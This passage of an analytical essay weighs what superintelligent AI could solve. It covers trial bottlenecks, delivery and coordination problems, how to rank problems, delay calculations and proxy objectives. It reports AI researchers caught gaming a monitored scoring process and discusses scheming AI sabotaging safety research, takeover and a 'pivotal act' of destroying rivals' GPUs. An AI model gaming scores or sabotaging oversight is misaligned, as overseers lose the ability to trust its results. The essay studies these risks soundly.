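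A larger trial began in September. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The main measure is how much lung capacity patients lose in a year, so the result will take at least that long. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which is also how long the typical patient survives. If the company's figures are accurate, AI shortened the early stage of development by between one and two and a half years, but most of the wait came after that stage.

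Mathematics doesn't have to wait for clinical trials, so it should show what intelligence can do when little else limits progress. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), reported that the results include work on two famous subjects, the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

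If most of the results hold up, they are strong evidence of high returns to intelligence in mathematics. But somebody still has to check the informal proofs, and even a Lean proof shows only that a statement follows from its assumptions. Mathematicians have to decide whether that statement is the one they wanted and whether it matters. A few hundred manuscripts arriving at once could keep the specialists in some fields busy for years.

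The evidence from biology is more contested. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since "helped discover" can describe a large or small contribution, but they suggest very different values of p. If the laboratory had already done most of the slow work, Claude may have sped up only the last part of the project.

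### Delivery

In a *delivery problem*, a working remedy exists but hasn't reached everyone who needs it. Polio has been one since 1955, when the United States licensed Jonas Salk's vaccine. An international eradication campaign began in 1988, when the disease was still paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year. The campaign has cut cases by more than 99 per cent, but the wild virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

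The last few cases of polio are hard to prevent for reasons that have little to do with the vaccine's design. The World Health Organization estimates that only about one infection in 200 causes lasting paralysis, so the virus can spread through a district before anybody notices. Vaccinators have to visit the same children several times, sometimes in places where gunmen have killed their colleagues. In Afghanistan, the Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination. Parents in Pakistan had reason to be suspicious after the CIA used a fake vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden. Where too few children are immune, the weakened virus in the oral vaccine can also mutate, spread and paralyse people.

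AI could find unmapped settlements in satellite images, predict where the virus will appear next and plan the vaccinators' routes. Amodei thinks that health campaigns leave plenty of room for smarter planning, and that inventions can make delivery easier. A single-dose malaria vaccine, for example, would remove the need to treat people each time they caught the disease. But even with better planning and easier delivery, vaccinators would still need local commanders to let them in.

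Amodei is more hopeful about delivery in medicine than in most other fields, because people generally do use new drugs once they exist. The polio campaign partly supports him, since it prevented nearly all cases without advanced AI. Success on that scale against malaria would be wonderful. But when the target is zero cases, the last 1 per cent can delay success for decades.

### Coordination

Climate change is partly a discovery problem, since nobody has a cheap way to make every kind of steel, cement or jet fuel without emissions. It is also a *coordination problem*, in which everyone would gain if all acted together but each does better by leaving the work to others. Suppose a country can avoid a tonne of emissions for $40, which prevents $100 of damage worldwide but only $3 of damage to the country itself. If every country makes such cuts, they all come out ahead, but a country that cuts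 alone loses $37 a tonne.

An invention might change this situation, though a cleverer analysis would not. If AI brought the cost down from $40 to $10, a country that cut emissions alone would still lose money. At $2, it would cut them for its own benefit, and no negotiation would be needed. Solar power has moved some way in this direction. The price of panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s, and many buyers now install them because they are cheap. Amodei thinks that savings from AI could make many of the objections to climate action moot. This is the strongest case for AI as a climate remedy, but it depends on the cost falling below what a country gains from its own cuts. A large fall that stopped short of that could still leave governments waiting for one another.

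AI might also help countries reach an agreement, for instance by detecting methane leaks that a government would prefer to hide. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter from Stellenbosch University for *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* (2026), edited by Flöther, Fay and Hoffmann, is doubtful about coordination in general. According to the chapter, a solution would have to be effective, affordable, quick and morally acceptable to all, and it may not exist. Acceptance by all is too strict a requirement, since countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer over objections from some of the companies that made them. That agreement was easier to reach because chemists could supply substitutes.

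### Conflicts of interest

In a *conflict of interest*, solving the problem makes somebody worse off. Every country could, in principle, agree to a treaty that benefits them all, but a landlord who has to give up land, or a general who is starving a city into surrender, has no such reason to agree.

Hunger is often a problem of this kind. The United Nations' *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World* (2025) estimated that 673 million people went hungry in 2024. In the 2020s, the world's food supply has been close to 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, which is more than most adults need. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen explained that people starve when they cannot grow, buy or otherwise claim food, which can happen even when there is plenty nearby. Famine struck Bangladesh in 1974, when food available per person was higher than in the surrounding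 years. Floods had put farm labourers out of work while the price of rice rose sharply.

AI could do a lot for the hungry by helping to develop better seeds, which would raise small farmers' incomes, and by warning governments of food shortages early enough for them to send cash. But better forecasts would also help merchants who hoard grain, so giving both merchants and relief agencies more intelligence may not change the balance of power between them. Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, which suggests that hungry people have often needed political influence more than a technical discovery.

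*The hard problems for superintelligence*, a Substack essay, makes a similar point about starvation and poverty, which it says people could end without new technology. It also lists changing habits and values among the problems that AI might fail to solve. A smoker usually knows that smoking is harmful, and religious disputes seldom end because one side hears a better argument. But the essay adds that a system superhuman at persuasion and manipulation might solve even these problems. If it settled a religious conflict by manipulating both sides, many people would reasonably regard this as a new problem.

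### Can intelligence get round its limits?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect the limits to hold for a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work. In one of their examples, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned buildings and production lines around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes could be dangerous.

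This argument is persuasive about hospitals and ministries but less so about mathematics, where a proof can be right before any institution has reorganised. The pace of adoption also depends on how badly people want something. During the pandemic, regulators who normally take years acted in months.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* also questions whether intelligence is a single thing that a system can have more of. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees are each good at what they need to do, and it would be odd to rank them on a single scale. So a system that is brilliant at language may lack the ability a particular problem requires. A system that was brilliant at everything might need so much time and computing power that its answer would come too late for the climate. The worry about missing abilities is sensible, and is a reason to test systems on the task in question. The chapter also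 questions whether superintelligence is anywhere near, but much of its evidence comes from literature on AI's failings that predates the systems of 2026. Its point about coordination does not depend on that evidence.

Amodei replies to such doubts that intelligence can gradually work around its limits. Researchers might use AI to build better models of human tissue and so need fewer animal experiments. AI might also help to design the particle accelerator that produces the missing data, or help governments to improve the trial system. Such changes would raise p in the formula. With s fixed at 100, raising p from 40 to 80 per cent increases the speed-up from 1.66 to 4.8, and raising it to 95 per cent increases the speed-up to 16.8.

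A commenter in LessWrong's thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought even Amodei was too cautious, because he seems to assume that AI will be only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years. The commenter saw no reason for it to stop there. Amodei does expect AI to help build better AI, but he thinks factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effect. By the formula, thinking faster about the same 40 per cent adds almost nothing beyond a certain point, so for the commenter to be right, a radically smarter system would have to find ways to shorten the other 60 per cent. It might do so, but nobody has a good estimate of how quickly. I expect it to happen sooner for tissue models than for the consent of governments.

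Some of these workarounds also have drawbacks. Amodei suggests that AI could help create jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. Some of that bureaucracy is surely wasteful, but some exists because researchers once harmed people in trials. A system that removed both kinds would be faster but would solve only part of the problem.

### "Emit now, fix later"

In October 2024, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said that the world would never meet its climate goals anyway and should commit fully to building data centres for AI. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* treats this as a gamble that future AI will fix the climate, and calls the risk unacceptable. For the gamble to succeed, the extra data centres must bring better AI sooner, the AI must find a remedy, and people must adopt it early enough to prevent more emissions than the data centres caused.

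The emissions are smaller than the rhetoric on either side suggests. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that electricity for all data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, and its central projection for 2035 was 300 million. That projection may be too low, given how quickly companies have been building since. An extra 300 million tonnes a year for ten years would total 3 billion tonnes, or about one month of the world's current emissions from energy. These figures are hard to reconcile with the chapter's warning that the attempt could lead to human extinction.

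A remedy that halved energy emissions would save about 19 billion tonnes for each year sooner it arrived. If the extra data centres brought it forward by one year, the gamble would break even at a probability of about 16 per cent. That probability has to cover every step. For example, someone might give a 50 per cent chance that AI finds such a remedy, a 50 per cent chance that the extra data centres make it arrive a year sooner, and a 30 per cent chance that governments and companies adopt it promptly. Multiplied together, these give 7.5 per cent, which is below the break-even point. The 30 per cent estimate is the hardest to defend, because AI research does less to speed up adoption than the other steps.

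Even if more hopeful estimates are right, the emissions may not be necessary. Companies can power data centres with clean electricity, though this may cost more or take longer. Most of the computing also has nothing to do with climate research, and a search for better battery materials cannot justify the emissions from generating advertisements.

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and a later remedy would not bring back a species or compensate someone who had already died in a heatwave. How much weight to give such people depends partly on how one values present harms relative to future ones, which climate economists express with discount rates. A simpler flaw in Schmidt's premise is that further emissions still do harm after a climate goal is missed, because the damage rises with each tenth of a degree. If it rises faster as the world gets hotter, as most economic models assume,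 expecting to miss the goal is a reason to value each avoided tonne more.

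## Which problems should come first?

Computing power, money and capable people's attention are limited, and work on one problem takes them away from others, so a problem that AI could solve quickly isn't necessarily the one to start with. People who rank global problems mostly use one of two methods, and cheap AI labour would change the rankings both produce.

### Two ways to rank problems

The Copenhagen Consensus, a think tank led by the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg, asks economists to estimate the costs and benefits of policies in dollars, then ranks the policies by benefit per dollar. Lomborg's book *Best Things First* (2023) recommends 12 of them, including better treatment of tuberculosis. He estimates that they would cost about $35 billion a year and return about $52 in benefits for each dollar. The method is much easier to apply to malaria nets, whose effects researchers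 have measured, than to preventing a war, for which nobody has run a trial.

Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good with limited money and time, usually starts with whole problems. Its members ask how much harm a problem does (scale), how much of it extra work would solve (tractability), and how little work it gets already (neglectedness). Multiplying the three gives a single number:

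good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

For example, one disease might kill a million people a year and receive $10 billion, while another kills 100,000 and receives $100 million. If 1 per cent more money would prevent 0.1 per cent of the deaths from either disease, an extra $1 million would save 10 lives if spent on the first, where it adds 0.01 per cent to the funding, and 100 if spent on the second, where it adds 1 per cent. The smaller disease comes first because it receives less money per death.

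Both methods estimate benefit per dollar, so they differ mainly in the evidence they require. The economists need a defined policy with known effects. The effective altruists can rank a problem before anyone has a policy, but they have to guess how tractable it is, and a wrong guess can completely change the ranking.

### How cheap AI labour changes the rankings

AI lowers the cost of some policies far more than others. Suppose a vaccine research programme and a malaria net programme each cost $100 million. The research would bring $1 billion in benefits and the nets $2 billion, so the nets come first, with $20 of benefits per dollar spent compared with $10 for the research. But $90 million of the research budget pays people to think, compared with $10 million of the net budget. If AI does that thinking for a tenth of the price, the research costs $19 million and the nets cost $91 million.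 The research then comes first, with about $53 of benefits per dollar compared with $22 for the nets, even though the total benefits of each programme haven't changed.

Tractability also rises unevenly, because bottlenecks hold some fields back more than others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect mathematics and computational biology to speed up more than drug development.

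How neglected a problem is could change within months. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI systems contribute as much research effort as humans do, the AI effort would grow at least 25-fold a year. A field with 200 specialists might gain the equivalent of 20,000 more, and the previous year's ranking of problems would be useless. But companies will send most of this labour where customers pay for it, so problems that mainly affect poor people may stay neglected, as may public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid.

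The prospect of cheap AI labour is also a reason to postpone some work. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, searching by hand today helps only until then. So both methods also need to account for what people would lose if the work were done later. A child with malaria needs treatment this week, for example, while a search for possible drug molecules can wait until it costs less.

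### Relieving present suffering

About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). Many die of conditions that doctors already know how to prevent, and Lomborg's figures suggest that preventing more of these deaths would be cheap. This is the best argument for starting with present suffering, because it concerns real people and remedies that work, and doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence.

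Fairness strengthens the argument. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom observes that old, sick or poor people have the most to gain from a successful superintelligence and often the least time to wait for it. Relief may also make later dangers easier to manage. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that as incomes rise, societies spend more on safety and become less likely to go to war.

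However, concern for people alive today can support two different policies. Using existing AI to plan vaccination routes adds little risk for anyone. Hurrying to build a far more powerful system that might cure ageing would expose the same sick and poor people to whatever risks the system carried. Bostrom thinks they should often accept those risks, but the case for vaccination doesn't depend on whether he is right.

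### Making AI itself safe

Anyone who gives an AI an important job assumes that it will do the job they had in mind. If a very capable system pursues something else, any vaccine it designs may be worthless or dangerous, and people may not get a second chance. Alignment would then come first because every other project depends on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone and want a global ban on developing advanced AI.

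A safety-first policy is more attractive if AI can do much of the safety work, and there is now some evidence that it can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems try to fix ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving way to users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

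For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted the result for the other copies to build on. The copies were not allowed to imitate the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions.

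Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed on three to five tests. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method makes no improvement on even one test. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60 per cent. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

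For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But in two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the AI researchers closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

The study also collected 30 ideas on seven of the faults from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. Starting the AI researchers from a human idea didn't help them.

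Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair contest. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited from luck. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training. A score of 65 per cent is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet was working specifically to raise the audit score, so the comparison probably overstates how well its training data worked.

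The monitors also caught the AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, they resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of this cheating produced a method that the study reported. But Chen and colleagues warn that these systems were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The results make the safety-first answer more practical where good tests exist. They say much less about faults that nobody can yet measure, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Nor did the study check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. (Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, whose models did the research.)

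*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how the remaining work could go wrong without anyone noticing. Even if no scheming AI sabotages the research, it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems detect. Developers who know that the research has found no solution can stop, but undetected errors would lead them to believe they had succeeded. AI may therefore make the measurable part of safety research much more tractable while the part that depends on judgement lags behind.

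### Building defences and better judgement

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes speeding up the uses of AI that would help people survive the arrival of more dangerous ones. Some tools, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers, would improve judgement. Others would help people cooperate, for instance by finding acceptable terms for a treaty or checking that countries keep to it. The rest would address particular dangers, including stolen AI models, engineered viruses and misaligned AI.

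The argument depends on the order in which abilities arrive. Suppose that from March 2028 AI can help attackers design a dangerous virus, but AI screening of synthetic DNA orders becomes reliable only in June. Attackers would have three months to order the DNA. A project that made screening reliable four months earlier would remove this opportunity, even if it had no long-run effect on technology.

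Forethought thinks such changes are realistic because companies do not develop every useful application as soon as they could. Other people could collect training data, design tests that developers would compete on, or persuade AI companies to reserve computing power. They could also remove obstacles to use. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American and British officials in sensitive areas cannot easily use the best available models. One organisation can do much of this work alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires rivals to agree.

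The proposal does well on neglectedness, since a forecast that prevents a war may earn its maker very little. Its success would be hard to check, because nobody can count the wars that better forecasts prevented. Forethought also warns that tools for coordination might help a small group take and keep power, and that tools for making unbreakable commitments might help people carry out extortion. Leaders might also ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that leaders already choose advisers partly for loyalty, and a more accurate forecaster would not change that.

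### One act to end the danger

Yudkowsky thinks a much more drastic step must come first. He calls it a *pivotal act*, a single action large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. His best-known example, from the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, is using AI to burn all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems. He offered it to show roughly how powerful such an act would need to be.

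He argues that aligning one system is not enough if another developer can build a dangerous one six months later. Somebody must stop every such developer. An AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to do this, and if people could do it without AI, they would not need to wait. So the first developers able to align a powerful system should use it for one task that prevents the others from destroying the world. A bounded task would suit a genie, the kind of AI described in section 1. It should also be easier to specify than a good future for everyone, which people could work out afterwards.

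Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees that humanity may need a large change of direction, but thinks that planning for one organisation to impose it makes developers more dangerous. If a laboratory intends to destroy everyone else's chips, its rivals have reason to fear that it will make a catastrophic mistake, and to rush to act first. The laboratory must also employ people who are willing to violate property rights and national borders for the greater good. Its chief executive might reasonably worry that one of them will take a copy of the AI and use it to pursue a different idea of the greater good.

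Critch would prefer many states and companies to make the change together, in stages. For example, he imagines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused.

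Yudkowsky's reply answers that particular example well, since the example would need something close to a world government, but it does not answer Critch's point about incentives. A plan to disable every rival might work if rivals never suspected it, but AI companies now watch one another closely and their employees talk to journalists. Even a successful act would only gain time, and the people who had just destroyed the world's computing industry would be in a strong position to decide how to use that time.

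### What people cannot leave to superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject, as a general rule, the argument against preparing for problems other than alignment. According to that argument, preparation is unnecessary because an aligned superintelligence could solve the other problems, and it would be wasted if the superintelligence were misaligned. They accept this reasoning for some tasks, such as the search for drugs.

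Some problems arise before there is AI capable of solving them. A group of people might seize control of a country or an AI company using AI systems much less capable than a superintelligence. This could happen sooner than a takeover by AI itself, because the systems would have willing human helpers who already held some power. If the group later controlled a superintelligence, nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.

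Other problems are best dealt with well before they arrive. Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules could affect how many drones they build later. Treaties take years to negotiate. Elected leaders and chief executives often serve for years, so people who want responsible leaders in charge when superintelligence arrives may have to choose them well beforehand. Countries could also deliberately postpone some problems, for example by agreeing not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System until they have had help deciding how to share what is there.

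Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever country first develops superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each country should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. If the value of a share rises with its square root, for instance, and total control is worth 1, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. Once one country has won, sharing can only leave it worse off.

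This is the most convincing reason to do some political work early, but it depends on two conditions. First, each side must value additional shares of the world less than its first share, which is true of most people but perhaps not of every ruler. Second, the winner must keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could make treaties much easier to enforce, for example by binding each country's automated forces to the terms. But because the bargain would be made early, countries might have to agree to it before they had a reliable way to enforce it.

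### What a year's delay is worth

If safety comes first, somebody has to decide how long everything else should wait. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. A better surgeon may be available next year, but the patient may not live that long. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today.

A simple version of the calculation starts from 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, in a population of about 8.2 billion. Its premise is very generous to AI, since success would end all deaths at once. Failure would kill everyone. On this premise, a year's delay costs 62 million lives, while each percentage point off the risk of extinction saves an expected 82 million. The delay is worthwhile for existing people if it reduces the risk by more than:

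62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76 percentage points

This slightly overstates the harm of waiting, because an early launch would save the people who die that year only if it succeeded. If the risk is 20 per cent, the threshold falls to about 0.61 percentage points. A year of safety work that reduced the risk from 20 to 18 per cent would easily exceed that threshold.

Bostrom's paper contains a more surprising number. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If x is the probability that AI kills everyone, launching immediately increases life expectancy when:

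(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. But the formula compares launching now with never launching. If launching later is also an option, waiting can be worthwhile at much lower risks. Under his basic timing formula, the best wait for a starting risk of 20 per cent depends on how much of the remaining risk safety work removes each year. It is about eight months if the work removes a tenth, about two and a half years if it removes half, and 15 months if it removes nine-tenths. If the work removes only a hundredth, launching at once is best, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

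Even these delays are probably too short. To give people an average of 40 more years to live, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of them die every year. That would mean about 205 million deaths in the coming year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are not old. His simplification therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait.

The threshold also depends heavily on what AI would achieve and on who counts:

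| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths, and only existing people count | 0.76 percentage points |
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| AI gives each person 20 more years | 0.25 |
| AI ends all deaths, and 100 billion future people also count | 0.06 |
| AI ends all deaths, and a trillion future people also count | 0.006 |

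The third row replaces the generous premise with one closer to very good medicine, which gives each person 20 extra years of life. Someone who dies during the delay loses those 20 years, while in an extinction the average person would lose 60, including the 40 they already expected. With this premise, the highest risk worth taking in Bostrom's choice between now and never falls from 97 per cent to 33 per cent. Slow delivery makes less difference than one might expect, because even if treatments take five years to reach people after launch, a year's delay still makes everyone wait a year longer.

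The last two rows also count people who will live only if humanity survives. A year's delay still means that the same number of present people die, but extinction now means far more lives lost, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk justifies waiting. Anyone who thinks people who never exist lose nothing will reject these rows and keep the first.

Other dangers limit how long it is worth waiting. If nuclear war and engineered diseases carry a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction that superintelligence would remove, a year's delay must also offset that 0.1 percentage points by making AI safer, however many future people count. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed such background dangers against the risk from AI, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He also concluded that selfish people who value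 their own survival should accept even larger risks, which is worrying because such people may be the ones deciding when to launch.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom is more cautious than that suggests. He says his models do not support any particular policy by themselves, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he emphasises that they omit other important factors, including the perspective of someone trying to minimise the risk of extinction. He advises moving quickly until developers have a system capable enough to matter, then being ready to pause while they test it. He expects them to learn more from a month with the real system than from a month of preparing for it. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could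 backfire, such as by moving the work to secret military projects.

The hardest number to estimate is how much a year of work would reduce the risk. Results like those of Chen and colleagues suggest that the reduction could be large, at least for faults that tests can detect. But if the tests miss the worst faults, the measured risk might fall by five percentage points and the actual risk by only half a point, which is less than the reduction required in the first row of the table. Developers would then launch with more confidence than the year's work justified.

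## How does a problem become an objective a machine can pursue?

People can give a machine only the parts of a goal that they manage to write down or demonstrate. A safety test that misses the worst faults is one example of this problem. What people leave out may not matter while the machine is weak, because a weak system finds few ways to meet the stated goal without doing what they intended, but a very capable system would find many more.

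### Five steps towards ending malaria

To turn "end malaria" into an objective, the health ministries in section 1 must name the harm, choose an indicator to measure it, set a target and a deadline, list what the system may not do, and choose who will check the result. If they skip any step, the system can satisfy the request in a way nobody wanted.

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If the ministries define the harm only as deaths, the system could build emergency wards and do nothing to control mosquitoes. More children would survive, but they would still fall ill several times a year, and some would suffer brain damage. So the ministries define the harm as both illness and death from malaria.

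The number of cases that clinics report is a convenient indicator because clinics already collect it, but a system could lower it by closing clinics or letting them run out of test kits, even as infections rose. Blood tests in a random sample of households are harder to distort because they also find infections in people who never went to a clinic.

Suppose the target is a survey in December 2035 that finds no malaria infections. The system could meet it by giving everyone antimalarial drugs that autumn, but the disease would return with the next rains, possibly in a drug-resistant form. If the target had no deadline, the system could keep doing promising research forever. The World Health Organization certifies a country as malaria-free only after at least three consecutive years without local transmission, and the ministries could use the same rule.

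The ministries require consent, protect other health services and set a budget because harmful measures could also reduce malaria. The mosquitoes that carry it bite mainly between dusk and dawn, so confining everyone behind screens every night would prevent many infections. Moving every nurse from childbirth and measles vaccination to malaria work might also help.

If the system also runs the surveys, it can lower the measured infection rate by sending testers to highland villages where mosquitoes are rare. An independent body should choose the households, and the system should have no access to that body's laboratories or records.

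The request has grown from "end malaria" to no locally acquired infections for three years running, starting by 2035. An outside body must confirm this through random surveys, and the system must work with consent, within budget and without cuts to other health services. This is a far better objective, but it still has gaps. For example, it would allow the system to drain a lake that a village depends on for fish.

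In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that people could never close all such gaps. Someone buying a household product may care about its price, safety, looks, reliability and much else. Even with a list of 24 criteria, the buyer would struggle to score the product on each one and decide how much each should count. People are also unaware of many of the values they rely on, so they cannot write them down.

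### A proxy that was wrong from the start

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people want. The best-known study of a bad proxy is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American health systems run programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so in the 2010s many health systems used commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. The study examined one widely used product, which used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their medical costs in the next. Health systems treated high predicted costs as a sign of high need. The software did not use the patient's race.

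The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and medical records showing how ill they were. The hospital automatically put forward patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The software predicted costs well, and patients with the same score cost about the same whatever their race. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust and discrimination, which make sick people less likely to get treatment. A patient who never gets an appointment costs very little, and the hospital would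 have mistaken that low cost for good health.

The researchers then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

This is the study's most famous result, but changing the proxy alone would not have achieved it. When the researchers trained new versions of the software on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group if the software predicted total costs, and 26.7 per cent if it predicted active chronic conditions. These figures are not strictly comparable with the simulation's, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which software that selects patients in advance can only predict.

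The software in this case did what its makers had designed it to do, and it had no way to change anyone's medical bills. *Goodhart's law* describes a different problem, in which a measure becomes less reliable because people aim at it. Heylighen gives the examples of teachers who teach to the test and scientists who split their findings into as many papers as possible. An AI that closes clinics to reduce reported malaria cases would be another example. Clinic reports might be a good indicator of malaria until a system had both a reason and the power to lower them.

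### What happens to whatever the objective omits

Suppose a clinic has 12 nurses. It assigns *a* of them to treating malaria, *b* to preventing it and *c* to childbirth, and the welfare of its patients is:

welfare = ln a + ln b + ln c

The logarithm, ln, makes each extra nurse on a task add less welfare than the one before, and it heavily penalizes leaving a task with almost no nurses. The best split is four nurses per task, which gives a welfare of about 4.16.

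A clinic starts with two nurses treating malaria, two preventing it and eight delivering babies, then lets an AI arrange the shifts. The person who wrote the AI's objective was thinking about malaria, so the objective is ln a + ln b, where a and b are the numbers of nurses treating and preventing malaria.

| Nurses for each malaria task | Nurses for childbirth | AI's objective | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
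| 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95 | 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 5.995 | 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

At first the AI raises welfare, because the clinic had too few nurses working on malaria. A manager who reviewed only that first change would conclude that the objective was good. After that, welfare falls. The last step in the table raises the objective by about 0.015 and lowers welfare by about 2.29. The objective can never exceed about 3.58, but welfare falls without limit as *c* approaches zero.

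Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. They first show that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above that level, the system could still trade some of it for more of an attribute in the objective.

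This is not always a disaster. The loss is unlimited only if two conditions hold. The first is that, for any level of welfare, the possible states of the world that are at least that good form a compact set (roughly, one that has boundaries in every direction and includes them). Pushing the world far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

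When both conditions hold, a system that fully optimizes its objective will eventually push welfare below any given level. This is true of every incomplete objective in the model, so choosing the included attributes more carefully does not help. In one example, a video recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the objective includes, total welfare eventually falls below its starting level.

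The result can fail if the clinic example changes slightly. If the law guarantees one nurse for childbirth, welfare cannot fall below 3.41. If welfare were a + b + c, moving every nurse to malaria would leave it at 12, because more of one kind of care would fully make up for less of another. The result also requires the omitted attribute to compete for resources. If malaria control left pregnant women healthy enough to need fewer nurses, childbirth care might improve even though the objective omitted it.

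The assumption of competition fits a health budget fairly well, and few people would accept more malaria treatment in exchange for no maternity care. The assumption that the system pursues its objective to the end is less realistic. Most current systems stop long before that, which is one reason badly worded requests to them usually do little damage.

### Capable models still exploit scoring rules

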